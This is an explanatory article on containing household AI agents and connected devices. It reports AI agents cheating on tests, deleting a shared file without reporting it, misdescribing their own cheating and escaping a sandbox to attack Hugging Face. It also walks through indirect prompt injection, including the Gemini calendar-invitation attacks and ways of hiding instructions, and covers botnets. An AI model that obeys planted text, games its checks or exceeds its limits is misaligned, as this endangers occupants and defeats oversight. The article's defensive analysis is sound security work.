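# Containing a compromised or misbehaving AI agent in a home full of connected devices

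## What does a household AI agent control, and what does it mean to contain it?

A household AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a person's requests. It might set a thermostat, search a mailbox, or place an order on a stored card. The voice assistants of the 2010s mostly matched spoken phrases to a fixed set of commands. An agent can turn a loosely worded request, such as getting the house ready for Friday's guests, into steps that involve the calendar, the heating, the front door and a grocery account.

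People want household AI agents because they can control many devices, and that same control is the security problem. Containment means limiting further harm after an outsider takes control of one part of the home or that part starts to misbehave. It differs from prevention, which tries to stop the first failure.

### The parts of a connected home

The router connects the devices in a home to each other and to the internet. Many small devices, such as locks and light bulbs, have only a short-range radio and depend on a hub, which passes commands to the home's devices. A hub can be a separate box, a program such as the free, open-source Home Assistant running on a small computer, or part of another device. The $99.99 Echo Dot speaker that Amazon (2026) announced in October contains both a hub and a Wi-Fi extender, so one device listens for requests, passes commands to locks and thermostats,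 and carries other devices' traffic.

The device makers' cloud services run outside the house, on servers that let an owner check a camera or start a vacuum from the office. The owner also has mail, calendar and shopping accounts, and usually a login with each device maker. An agent seldom needs the owner's password for any of these, because it holds an access token, a digital credential that lets a program act on an account or device. Each token has a scope, the list of things it allows. Someone who copies a token can generally do whatever the agent could do with it, until the token expires or the owner cancels it.

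Suppose someone in the kitchen says "lock the front door". The speaker detects its wake word and passes the recording to software that turns speech into text. The text goes to the model with a list of available tools and, often, the current state of the devices. The model outputs a structured call that names the tool, the device and the desired state. Ordinary software around the model attaches the access token and sends the call to the hub. The hub translates it into the lock's radio protocol, transmits it and reads back the new state, and the agent composes a spoken reply. The lock receives a routine command from its hub, with nothing to show whether the householder asked for it or a stranger's text prompted it.

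Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, timed the later part of this process in a home automation setup they used every day. Three agents, on a Mac mini, a small Intel computer and an Android phone, communicated by MQTT, a system in which programs publish messages to named topics through a central broker. Across 150 commands to switch a light, messages took an average of 36.4 milliseconds to get from agent to broker. Home Assistant then took 28.6 milliseconds to read the light's state, 27.6 to change it and 24.1 to confirm the change. The whole sequence averaged 117 milliseconds, and 95 per cent of commands finished within 152. These figures exclude the time taken to recognise speech and run the model. Even with the half second or so that a door lock's motor adds, a person has no realistic chance to step in once the agent has issued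 a command.

### The agents on sale in late 2026

Google is replacing its older Assistant with Gemini for Home, which was still in Early Access in late November. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google had finished speeding up common light and thermostat commands for Early Access users, and that Assistant will leave home devices in August 2027. Amazon's agent, Alexa+, can make payments as well as operate devices. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that Amazon was adding voice checkout for bookings through Amazon Wallet in July.

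Apple entered the field in October with HomeView, a $299 display that runs a beta of its upgraded assistant, Siri AI. Apple launched HomeView alongside a lock, a thermostat and a video doorbell from partner companies. Siri AI relies on Google's Gemini technology (Herrera, 2026, *Apple's new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri*). Apple promises that Siri AI will act across apps and draw on the user's Messages and Calendar when the display is paired with a recent iPhone.

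Samsung is less far along. *Samsung is testing agentic SmartThings features to run smarter automations* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports an unreleased feature called "Agentic Home" in the code of the company's SmartThings app. The code mentions a small model on the phone and a connection to OpenAI's Codex agent, but Samsung may never ship the feature. Home Assistant lets owners choose their own model. *2026.10* (Nijhof, 2026), the notes to its October release, lists a feature named "Connect your AI in one click", and *2026.12* (Nijhof, 2026) presents a next generation of voice control for users to try.

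The capabilities these products combine matter more for security than the differences between them. A single agent can now both read messages from strangers and send commands to a front door.

### Compromise, misbehaviour and spread

A compromised agent is one that an outsider is steering. A misbehaving agent does harmful or unauthorised things with no attacker involved. For example, an agent asked to cut the gas bill might turn the boiler off during a frost, causing the pipes to burst. A stronger password may keep an intruder out, but it wouldn't prevent this mistake. A minimum temperature that the agent can't change protects the pipes whether the agent is compromised or misbehaving. One advantage of containment is that it can work without anyone knowing why the agent went wrong.

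Language models have made agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent takes in text, sound or images as data but obeys them as instructions. The owner's request and the contents of an email reach the model in the same stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates what the model should act on from what it should only read. An attacker needs no password or access to the home network, and may only need to send something that the agent will read later. Researchers have operated devices in a home this way by sending a calendar invitation to a Gemini user.

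In lateral movement, an intruder goes from one compromised component to others in the same home or set of accounts. Some of it looks like conventional hacking, as when an infected TV box guesses a camera's password or malware on a laptop finds a saved login and opens the mailbox with it. An agent adds a quieter form. A steered assistant can send a command to the hub, and the hub carries it out without anyone having broken into it, because the assistant has permission to give such commands.

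A component's blast radius is the set of other components that someone who controls it can command or infect, directly or through other components. A light bulb that accepts commands and sends none has a blast radius of zero. A hub's blast radius includes every device it operates.

### Where the agent runs

The model behind an agent can run in a company's data centre, on hardware in the home, or partly in each. Zhan and colleagues describe a cloud-hosted arrangement in which both the model and the software that calls its tools run on the provider's servers, which send commands back to the devices over the internet. This lets the provider log actions and enforce rules in one place, but it also gives attackers a single target, and readings from inside the home routinely leave it.

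When agents run locally, an outsider cannot spy on their data by watching traffic to a cloud provider and must get into a machine inside the home. An attacker anywhere can still steer a local agent with a malicious email. No central point checks the commands, small computers cannot run a full set of safety checks, and an attacker who compromises one agent can use it to reach others on the same network. Mixed designs keep quick device commands in the home and send heavier reasoning to the cloud. Zhan and colleagues warn that such a design has the weaknesses of both local and cloud designs unless its builders divide the work carefully.

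Most homes still rely on the cloud to run AI. Mohit Agrawal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research whom Herrera quoted, described most of the smart speakers and hubs now in homes as low-cost devices that cannot run AI themselves. Local control of devices does not imply that the agent runs locally. Mehta (2026) reported in *Samsung's updated SmartThings takes a few notes from One UI's Now Brief* that SmartThings became able to operate devices over Wi-Fi without an internet connection in October. A model that chooses the commands could still run anywhere.

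A home system described as local can still send data out of the home. Zhan and colleagues recorded a ten-minute session of 50 messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands, and found that the computer serving as their hub sent nothing outside the private network. Ten calls to a cloud model, by comparison, sent 64,981 bytes to three outside addresses. This comparison overstates how much data the local design keeps at home, because the hub result covers only device traffic. The testbed's model calls also went over the internet to commercial providers, so by the definitions above this was a mixed design. The researchers offer the comparison as a rough guide, not a controlled experiment.

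In their next, more worrying test, they sent the agent on the phone a 109-kilobyte dump of sensor data. This was more than its local model could take in, so the agent software switched to a cloud provider without notifying anyone. Traffic on the message broker looked the same as before, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The switch was visible in ten lookups of the provider's internet address, where normal operation had produced none. An attacker who can flood an agent with data could therefore make it send a household's private readings out of the house through the cloud fallback, which the software's designers had included to keep the service running.

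The experiments show that "local" describes how a system is running at a given moment, and that a householder may have no way of telling when it stops running locally. They do not support the researchers' stronger conclusion that the choice of architecture determines security more than any safeguard in the model or its prompt. The experiments used one testbed, excluded prompt injection from the start, and evaluated no defences, so they never compared architectural safeguards with those in the model or prompt.

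### Why containment assumes failure

One reason to assume that something will fail is that small risks add up across many components. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten components in a home has an independent 3 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. The probability that none is compromised is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 0.74, so roughly one such household in four would have at least one compromise that year. Halving the risk of every component would be difficult, and about one household in seven would still have a compromise.

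Households also cannot prevent many of these failures. The Mirai botnet of 2016 spread through cameras and other devices that had left the factory with known passwords. In February 2026, in a case that Zhan and colleagues cite, compromised credentials gave access to about 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums in different people's homes. Careful owners had little extra protection. Agents are also harder to predict than the parts of older distributed systems, which had fixed, programmed behaviour. An agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next and depends on natural language, some of it from strangers.

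Containment also removes useful functions, since somebody wanted nearly every link that lets a failure spread. Disconnecting an assistant from the hub stops it from opening the door for a plumber as well as for a burglar. Cutting every link would fully contain any failure but leave the owner with unconnected gadgets, so the practical question is which commands each link needs to carry.

### An example household

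The example household has ten components: an assistant, a mail and calendar account, a shopping account with a stored card, a hub, a door lock, a boiler, a camera, a robot vacuum, a cheap TV box and a laptop. The links between them are illustrative assumptions. Real homes will have more links in some places and fewer in others.

The assistant can act on both accounts and on the hub, which controls the lock, boiler, camera and vacuum. Incoming mail can steer the assistant. The TV box can attack the hub, the camera and the laptop over their shared network, and the laptop holds saved logins to both accounts. If nothing limits the spread, the blast radius of each starting point is everything that can be reached from it through these links.

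| Compromised component | Direct links to | Other components within reach |
|---|---|---|
| TV box | hub, camera, laptop | 9 of 9 |
| Laptop | both accounts | 8 of 9 |
| Mail and calendar account | assistant | 7 of 9 |
| Assistant | both accounts, hub | 7 of 9 |
| Hub | lock, boiler, camera, vacuum | 4 of 9 |
| Shopping account, lock, boiler, camera or vacuum | none | 0 of 9 |

An attack through the mailbox starts when a stranger sends an email containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant reads the email while summarizing the day's messages and follows the instructions. Through the assistant's access tokens, the stranger can now reach the shopping account and the hub, and through the hub can command the lock, the boiler, the camera and the vacuum. Counting the assistant, that is seven of the nine components other than the mailbox. The TV box and the laptop are out of reach because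 neither the assistant nor the hub is linked to them. Only the first step involves a trick, and after that every component works as designed.

An attacker who starts from the TV box, a cheap device that contains no AI, gets further and can reach all nine other components. The shared network gives direct access to the hub, the camera and the laptop. The hub gives access to the lock, the boiler and the vacuum, and the laptop's saved logins give access to the mail and shopping accounts. The attacker can then steer the ninth component, the assistant, by planting a message in the mailbox it reads.

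The count gives every component equal weight, although an open front door matters more than a vacuum that has left its dock. It shows what an attacker could reach but doesn't estimate how likely each step is to succeed. It also omits the router and the makers' cloud services. A breach like the one at DJI would let an attacker into this household through the vacuum, but the attacker could reach nothing else from there. In a real home, a vacuum on the shared network might be as dangerous as the TV box. Moving the assistant from a data centre to a computer in the hallway would not change the numbers, because it would still receive the same mail and command the same hub.

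## How does an attacker, or the agent's own error, turn into a physical action?

The mailbox attack on the example household works only if the assistant follows a stranger's instructions as if they came from the owner. Those instructions can arrive in an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document or a web page, and they take effect when the owner asks a question that makes the assistant fetch them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the agent through material it reads, and the user is the victim.

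The owner may not notice the attacker's instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to hide them: text in nearly the same colour as the page, Unicode characters that the model reads but the screen does not display, and words encoded in images or sound. An attacker can reach more victims with almost no extra effort, since one poisoned web page can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it.

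### Why a language model confuses data with instructions

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command.

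Language models have no such separate channel for the text they fetch. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends and train the model to ignore commands inside it. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither prevents every attack. The model's output also varies from run to run, so a wording that fails once may work on the next attempt.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker often needs a second trick, called a jailbreak, to get past the refusal. This training does little to protect a home because, as Brodt and colleagues note, getting the text in front of the model may be enough when the instructions ask for something the model would ordinarily do. A request to turn on a boiler, for example, is suspicious only if it comes from the wrong person, and the model cannot reliably tell who made it.

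### The calendar-invitation attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that such attacks worked on products in use. They attacked three assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts and reported the results to Google in February 2025. An attacker needed the victim's email address and a way to send an invitation, but no special hardware or expertise in machine learning.

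Gemini's design already included some containment. A central model, the orchestrator, planned each task and passed parts of it to specialised agents, such as those for mail, calendar and home devices. Only the orchestrator could start an agent. Each agent shared only its output, not its working material.

The researchers put their instructions in the title of a meeting invitation. When the owner asked about the week's events, the orchestrator started the calendar agent, which returned the event titles, including the poisoned one. The researchers' instructions were now part of the orchestrator's conversation. The instructions were to do nothing until the owner next said something common, such as "thank you". When the owner did, the orchestrator started the home agent, which opened the windows. In other runs, the home agent switched on the boiler or the lights.

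The delay let the attack bypass the rule against agents starting one another. The orchestrator, not the calendar agent, started the home agent. The rule allowed this, and it looked like a response to the owner.

The study sets out 14 scenarios in five classes.

| Class of threat | What the planted text does | Scenarios, with the study's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes what the assistant says in one conversation | Abusive speech (High), spam (Medium), phishing (Very High) |
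| Long-term memory poisoning | Adds an entry to the memory that the assistant uses in every conversation | Disinformation (Low) |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the agent that fetched the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (Medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Starts a different agent | Opening windows (Critical), switching on the boiler (High), switching lights (High) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens other apps on the phone | Live video of the user (Critical), sending out emails (Critical), a worm (Critical), sending out meeting details (Very High), locating the user (High), downloading a file (Medium) |

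Nassi and colleagues ran 11 of the 14 attacks, all except phishing, a worm and disinformation. They argued that phishing would work because spam containing a link had worked, and that a worm could spread by collecting a victim's contacts and emailing itself to them. For disinformation, they relied on an earlier demonstration by the researcher Johann Rehberger.

The attacks through other apps worked only on Android, where Gemini had permission to launch them. When Gemini opened the attacker's web address, the site could estimate the phone's location from its IP address, start a download, or receive data added to the end of the web address. The researchers used that last method to extract the titles of six meetings and, in another run, the subject line of an email. They also had Gemini open a Zoom link, which sent the victim's camera feed to the attacker's meeting.

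The example household's ten components do not include a phone. If its assistant ran on a phone with these permissions, a stranger who steered the assistant could reach the browser, the video app and perhaps other apps that a link can open, in addition to the seven components counted earlier.

### Risk scores and Google's response

The researchers rated the danger by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a car cybersecurity standard. An attack's impact is the highest of its ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and what the victim has to do. Going by the study's description, a typical invitation attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, in that order. That averages 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed to count as "very likely". The researchers then use a matrix to combine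 impact and likelihood into a risk level.

The study reports that 73 per cent of the threats pose a High to Critical risk, but its own list puts ten of the 14, or 71 per cent, in that range. That share does not depend on fine judgements about likelihood, because the matrix would still place the same ten at High or above if every attack were one grade less likely.

The impact ratings are easier to dispute. The open window is rated Critical because someone could photograph the occupant through it; burglary risk alone would have made it Very High. Email theft is also rated Critical, although the demonstration extracted only a subject line.

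Google asked for 90 days to deploy defences and in June 2025 supplied a statement for the paper. By then it had extended user confirmation to more actions, including control of devices, improved its detection of suspicious links, and added classifiers that filter out malicious instructions. Google's testers reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences worked. In the statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks against live products.

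The study also gives a much lower estimate, in which no threat exceeds Medium, but that estimate assumes five defences that the researchers propose, not the ones Google deployed. One of the five compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside text, and prompts the user when the results differ. The researchers did not test their attacks against these defences, but assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, advanced knowledge of AI, details of how the defences work and months of preparation. With those assumptions, the six scores for likelihood average 1.17, just under the cutoff of 1.2 for "unlikely". If any one score were a point higher, the attacks would become "moderately likely" and six of the 14 threats, including the open window, would return to High.

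Google's business product Gemini Enterprise was also open to this kind of attack. In GeminiJack, a December 2025 case that Brodt and colleagues review, an attacker could make it leak company data by sharing a document or a calendar invitation, without the victim clicking on anything. The case involved no home devices, so it is not evidence that the defences in Google's home products failed.

Some of Google's newer models are hard for an attacker to hijack. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of indirect prompt injection. According to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the probability of a successful hijack across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Models with downloadable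 weights, which an owner with enough hardware could run at home, did much worse than closed ones.

If an attacker sent invitations to 10,000 households and even the best of these figures, 2.3 per cent, carried over, about 230 attacks would succeed. However, the test was not designed to measure home products, and a confirmation step or a limit on device commands could still stop an attack after the model followed the planted text.

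### The stages of a prompt-based attack

Brodt and colleagues argue that these attacks now resemble malware and that defenders should study the whole sequence, which the paper divides into seven stages. The attacker gets text in front of the model (initial access), overcomes the model's refusals and restrictions (privilege escalation), has it examine what it can reach (reconnaissance), and makes the text remain beyond one conversation (persistence). The attacker then sends the model new instructions (command and control), spreads the attack to other agents, apps or people (lateral movement), and carries out the attack's purpose (actions on objective). Attackers can skip stages or combine them.

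By their count, the invitation attack covers five stages, all except reconnaissance and command and control. It didn't need reconnaissance because its designers wrote each invitation title for a known assistant and device, and it didn't need command and control because they fixed the planted instructions in advance.

For a household, persistence is the stage most likely to cause trouble after the owner thinks the attack is over. A poisoned calendar invitation can steer the assistant again whenever a question about the calendar brings it up, until the invitation is deleted. But if the planted text has also added an entry to the assistant's long-term memory, that entry remains after the deletion and affects every later conversation.

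The paper applies the seven stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached at least four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then did. No case went beyond five. The sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the trend shows that longer attacks have become feasible, but not how often criminals use them. A longer attack isn't necessarily worse for a home, because one that skips persistence and reconnaissance can still unlock a door.

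### Speech and screens mistaken for commands

An agent with a microphone or camera can also act on words that no attacker planted, such as television dialogue, a conversation between two people or text on a screen. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a small benchmark that tests whether agents can tell these from real requests. Two researchers acted out scripted scenes in a room with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television, and the benchmark scores agents on 17 of the resulting video clips. For each clip, the agent receives a proposed action, such as turning off a light, and must carry it out, block it or ask the user.

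Fourteen clips called for no action. Of the other three, two contained genuine commands and one showed a real fall, which should have set off an emergency alert. Some scenes came in pairs that differed only in the detail that mattered, such as a fall and a yoga pose.

The comparison began with simple detectors that respond to a wake word, a body position or a phrase on a screen. Zhang and colleagues judged how each would behave rather than running it, and concluded that one would act on every clip, correctly three times and wrongly 14 times. Real detectors would also miss some events.

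They did run nine set-ups based on AI models that take in images and sometimes sound. Some used one model, and others had several models vote, divide the work or judge each other's decisions. These set-ups failed in the opposite way, by not acting when they should have. All nine missed the fall, and eight carried out none of the three required actions. The ninth, in which one model judged between the answers of two others, carried out one of the spoken commands.

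The models rarely acted when they should not have. Most set-ups made that mistake on at most one of the 14 clips, but a model that received an automatic transcript of the speech along with the video made it on four. The transcripts made the model less safe, apparently because they contained errors.

Instead of acting or refusing, one model that processes sound directly asked the user for confirmation on 82 to 100 per cent of the clips, depending on how much background it received. Being asked is less annoying than being ignored, but someone lying on the floor may be unable to answer. The questions did not reflect careful judgement either, since the model changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds.

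The benchmark had only three clips that called for action, too few to measure how often an agent ignores its owner. An agent that carried out 60 per cent of genuine commands would still fail all three about 6 per cent of the time. The models tested were also fairly small and did not include Gemini for Home or Alexa+. The larger vision model needed about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a typical home computer has.

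The benchmark provides firmer evidence about how to score such agents. A program that blocked every action would be right on 82 per cent of the clips, and none of the nine model set-ups did better, so a test that counts only correct decisions can reward an assistant that does nothing. The researchers suggest using a sensitive physical sensor to detect possible falls and a model to rule out false alarms. Always choosing the better of the detectors and the vision model would give the right answer on 16 of the 17 clips, but they have not built a system to make that choice.

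### Harmful actions in pursuit of the owner's goal

An agent can also understand the owner's request correctly but carry it out in a harmful way. Gray Swan tested 20 models for a related failure, cheating to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times.

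OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models means little. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

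In one of the scenarios, an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A household agent might clear space on a camera's memory card in the same way and erase the recording of a break-in.

A model that resists instructions injected through outside text can still misbehave when there is no attacker. Google's Gemini 4 family includes the two models most resistant to injection in Gray Swan's tests, yet the family cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, so an owner who knows only that a speaker runs Gemini cannot judge how it will behave. These figures do not estimate how often agents cheat in homes, where the tasks are different and usually nothing scores the result.

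Other tests found the same behaviour. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations without prompting any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five models cheated at least once. AISI's automated monitor may miss some cases, so its results are minimum estimates. When the testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time, so a householder who asks an agent what it did last night may not get a reliable answer.

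Misbehaving agents have also caused damage outside a test. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

Everyday reports are more numerous but much less certain. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public accounts of agents misbehaving, which its compilers sorted with a language model and did not verify. They labelled 43.4 per cent of the accounts as overeagerness, 17.2 per cent as destructive actions and 6.6 per cent as unauthorised access, with some overlap. About a fifth described harm that was costly to repair or worse, including 121 cases of severe harm. The published accounts come from GitHub, Hacker News and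 LessWrong, where programmers are heavily represented. The site doesn't count the occasions when an agent behaved well, so the collection shows what kinds of mistakes people complain about but not how often a home agent makes them.

The home testbed's unannounced switch to a cloud provider, described earlier, was a minor case that occurred without a hidden instruction from an outsider.

### Which harms need an attacker

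Almost any single device command can go wrong without an attacker. A window may open because a stranger planted text in an invitation, because the agent mistook a line from a film for a request, or because it was trying to cool the house cheaply. Deleted calendar entries and unwanted purchases can happen in the same ways. The agent may also fail to notice that someone has fallen, even without an attack, and it may miss more falls if it has become more cautious to resist attacks.

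Some harms require an attacker because someone must be ready to exploit the action. A window opened by mistake may only let out some heat, but a burglar who sent the invitation can choose when it opens and wait outside. Secret live video needs someone to receive the call. An agent can expose private data by accident, but it takes an attacker to direct it to a particular person who wants it.

The attacker may be someone the victim knows. Nassi and colleagues suggest that a spouse or boss might want to track the victim's location, and a former friend might want to get into the victim's home. Google Calendar lets users restrict automatic invitations to known senders, which blocks invitations from strangers but not from these people.

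Whether a harmful action comes from an attack or from the agent's own error affects which defences can help. A filter for malicious instructions can't catch an error in the agent's own plan. Asking the owner to confirm before the agent opens a window can catch both attacks and errors, provided the owner reads the request before approving it.

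## What did Mirai and later botnets show about how household devices are taken over?

Criminals were taking over large numbers of household devices well before language models could operate them. They usually combine the devices into a botnet, a network of compromised devices that one operator controls. The operator can then launch a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which all the devices send traffic to one website or server until it can no longer respond to anyone else.

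Mirai appeared in August 2016 and is among the most closely studied of these botnets. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed it for seven months. They monitored 4.7 million unused internet addresses, where hardly anyone has a reason to send traffic. They could recognise Mirai's probes because of a programming shortcut, which set a normally random number in each probe to match the destination address. They counted 116.2 billion such probes, compared with the roughly 86 expected by chance.

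### How Mirai spread

A device infected with Mirai scanned random internet addresses for other devices that accepted remote logins over Telnet, an old text-based protocol. When one answered, the infected device tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a built-in list of 62. Many pairs on the list were the factory settings of particular cameras, video recorders, routers and printers.

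If a login worked, the infected device sent the target's address, username and password to a server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, identified the type of hardware and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name and shut down rival malware and the remote login service. It then waited for attack orders while searching for more victims.

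If exactly one of the 62 username and password pairs worked on a device, and every pair was equally likely to be tried, a visit of ten guesses had about a 16 per cent chance of success. On average, the first successful login would come on about the sixth visit. Six visits did not take long because so many infected devices were searching at once.

Mirai's first scan came from a single address at a US hosting company on 1 August 2016. The botnet emerged soon afterwards, with 834 devices starting to scan within a minute. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infected devices settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

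Antonakakis and colleagues identified the type of device in fewer than a third of the responses they collected. Most of these were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, many from a few large manufacturers such as Dahua, Huawei and ZTE. Most infected devices were in homes. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) traced more than 87 per cent of Mirai-infected addresses to consumer broadband networks.

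### The attacks of 2016

On 21 September 2016 Mirai's operators attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average attack on the site since 2012. A month later they attacked Dyn, a company whose servers translated website names into internet addresses, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The intended targets were probably PlayStation and other gaming services, which the same botnet was attacking that day. Antonakakis and colleagues think Dyn's other customers suffered incidentally.

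Mirai accounts for more of the Krebs attack than of the Dyn attack. About 96 per cent of the addresses sampled from the Krebs attack also appeared in the researchers' record of Mirai scans, compared with 71 per cent for Dyn, so other machines may have taken part in the Dyn attack.

The devices were weak, and most scanned at less than 250 bytes per second. Their owners probably lost little more than some bandwidth, so they had little reason to look for the cause.

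### Why a reboot worked, and why it often did not last

Mirai deleted its own file and ran only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off erased it. But the device could be infected again, because it still had its factory password and hundreds of thousands of infected devices were trying that password.

Çetin and colleagues tested this with seven vulnerable devices: a camera, a printer, a router, a satellite TV receiver and three network storage units. They infected all seven, rebooted them and found no trace of Mirai running. They then reconnected each device to the internet three times. On average, reinfection took one minute and 50 seconds for the router and 47 minutes for the slowest storage unit. The paper's list of results shows that six of the seven devices were reinfected within an hour, although its text gives the figure as five of six.

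The camera was the exception, staying uninfected for 48 hours with its factory password unchanged. It refused all logins for 30 minutes after a wrong guess, and Mirai guessed so often that the camera stayed locked. This crude limit on attempts protected the camera even though the manufacturer never fixed the underlying weakness.

Reinfection was less common in real homes than in the laboratory. Researchers followed 97 customers of a European internet provider after an infection, and only five showed signs of Mirai again in the next five months. Some customers may have left the device unplugged, or reset a router in a way that hid the device from the internet. The researchers considered such explanations but found none satisfactory, since even customers who received no warning were rarely reinfected quickly.

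### Software flaws and devices infected before sale

Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September 2016, and competing operators soon built their own versions. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 separate groups of control servers.

From 26 November, one version of Mirai switched from using passwords to exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely, so a unique password on every router would not have stopped it. This version caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom and pushed Mirai to its peak. Deutsche Telekom could update its routers automatically, which probably explains much of the decline that followed.

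Later botnet operators could use devices that were infected before or during set-up, without having to break in. *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (Krebs on Security, 2026) describes the BadBox botnets, which consisted mainly of unofficial Android TV boxes. Some boxes came with malware installed, and others picked it up during set-up, when the owner had to install an app from an unofficial store. Researchers identified the first BadBox in 2023, and BadBox 2.0 followed after a disruption in 2024. In a July 2025 lawsuit, Google put BadBox 2.0 at more than ten million devices engaged in advertising fraud. Third-party merchants sell such boxes for $40 to $400 through Amazon, Walmart and other large online retailers. Buyers cannot tell from the shop that a box is risky, and a strong password does not remove malware that is already installed.

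Botnet operators also found that renting out infected devices as residential proxies brought a steadier income than DDoS attacks. A residential proxy relays a paying customer's traffic through a home internet connection, so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. Some relays run on TV boxes, and others are hidden in phone games and free apps whose users have not knowingly agreed to take part. In October 2025 Krebs on Security reported that the operators of Aisuru, a botnet behind a series of record DDoS attacks that year, had rebuilt it to rent out infected devices as proxies. Krebs later wrote that some activity blamed on Aisuru had probably come from another botnet, Kimwolf.

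### How rented relays let outsiders past the router

A home router normally blocks connections that begin outside the home. A relay gets around this because the device inside the home first connects to the relay company, then forwards requests from the company's customers.

Relay companies knew the danger and blocked requests for the private addresses that devices use inside a home. But their filters blocked only private addresses that customers requested directly, so Kimwolf's operators got round them by setting up domain names that pointed to those addresses. The relay then delivered the request to itself or to another device in the home.

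Many of those neighbouring devices had no defences. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security firm Synthient, bought several of the TV box models most common in Kimwolf. Nearly all had shipped with a debugging service switched on, which gave anyone on the same network full control without a password.

Synthient counted more than two million devices infected by Kimwolf, about two-thirds of them TV boxes. The Chinese security firm XLab estimated at least 1.8 million. XLab also recorded 2.7 million internet addresses, but warned that this was not a count of devices because a home's internet address can change. According to Brundage, after one takedown of its control servers, Kimwolf grew from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days by using the relays of a single company, IPIDEA.

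IPIDEA blamed the weakness on an old testing module and said it had fixed the problem, and Brundage agreed that the fix appeared to work. Brundage had warned 11 relay companies about the weakness in December 2025 but saw Kimwolf's operators use only IPIDEA. The fix blocks only this method, and the TV boxes still accept commands from any other device that can reach them.

Krebs gives the example of a friend who stays for a few days and joins the Wi-Fi with a phone that contains a hidden relay app. By the time the friend leaves, Kimwolf's operators have used the phone to infect a digital photo frame and a TV box. In the example household, the phone would be an eleventh component, present for one weekend, and the infected TV box would remain after the phone was gone.

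In the earlier table, the TV box could reach all nine components. The Kimwolf reports support the first step, taking over the box, much better than the later steps to other devices. Kimwolf spread to devices with an open debugging service, and its operators used them for DDoS attacks, advertising fraud, account takeovers and copying websites. Krebs does not describe the operators unlocking doors or sending commands to smart-home hubs. An attacker would usually need a second weakness to get from the TV box to the hub or the laptop.

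Riley Kilmer, whose company Spur tracks relay traffic, told Krebs on Security that a relay service's customer who knows of a relay inside a particular business can choose that relay and "locally pivot", meaning move to other machines on the business's network. A stalker or burglar who found the right household among a relay company's listings could try the same thing there.

### Arrests and takedowns in 2026

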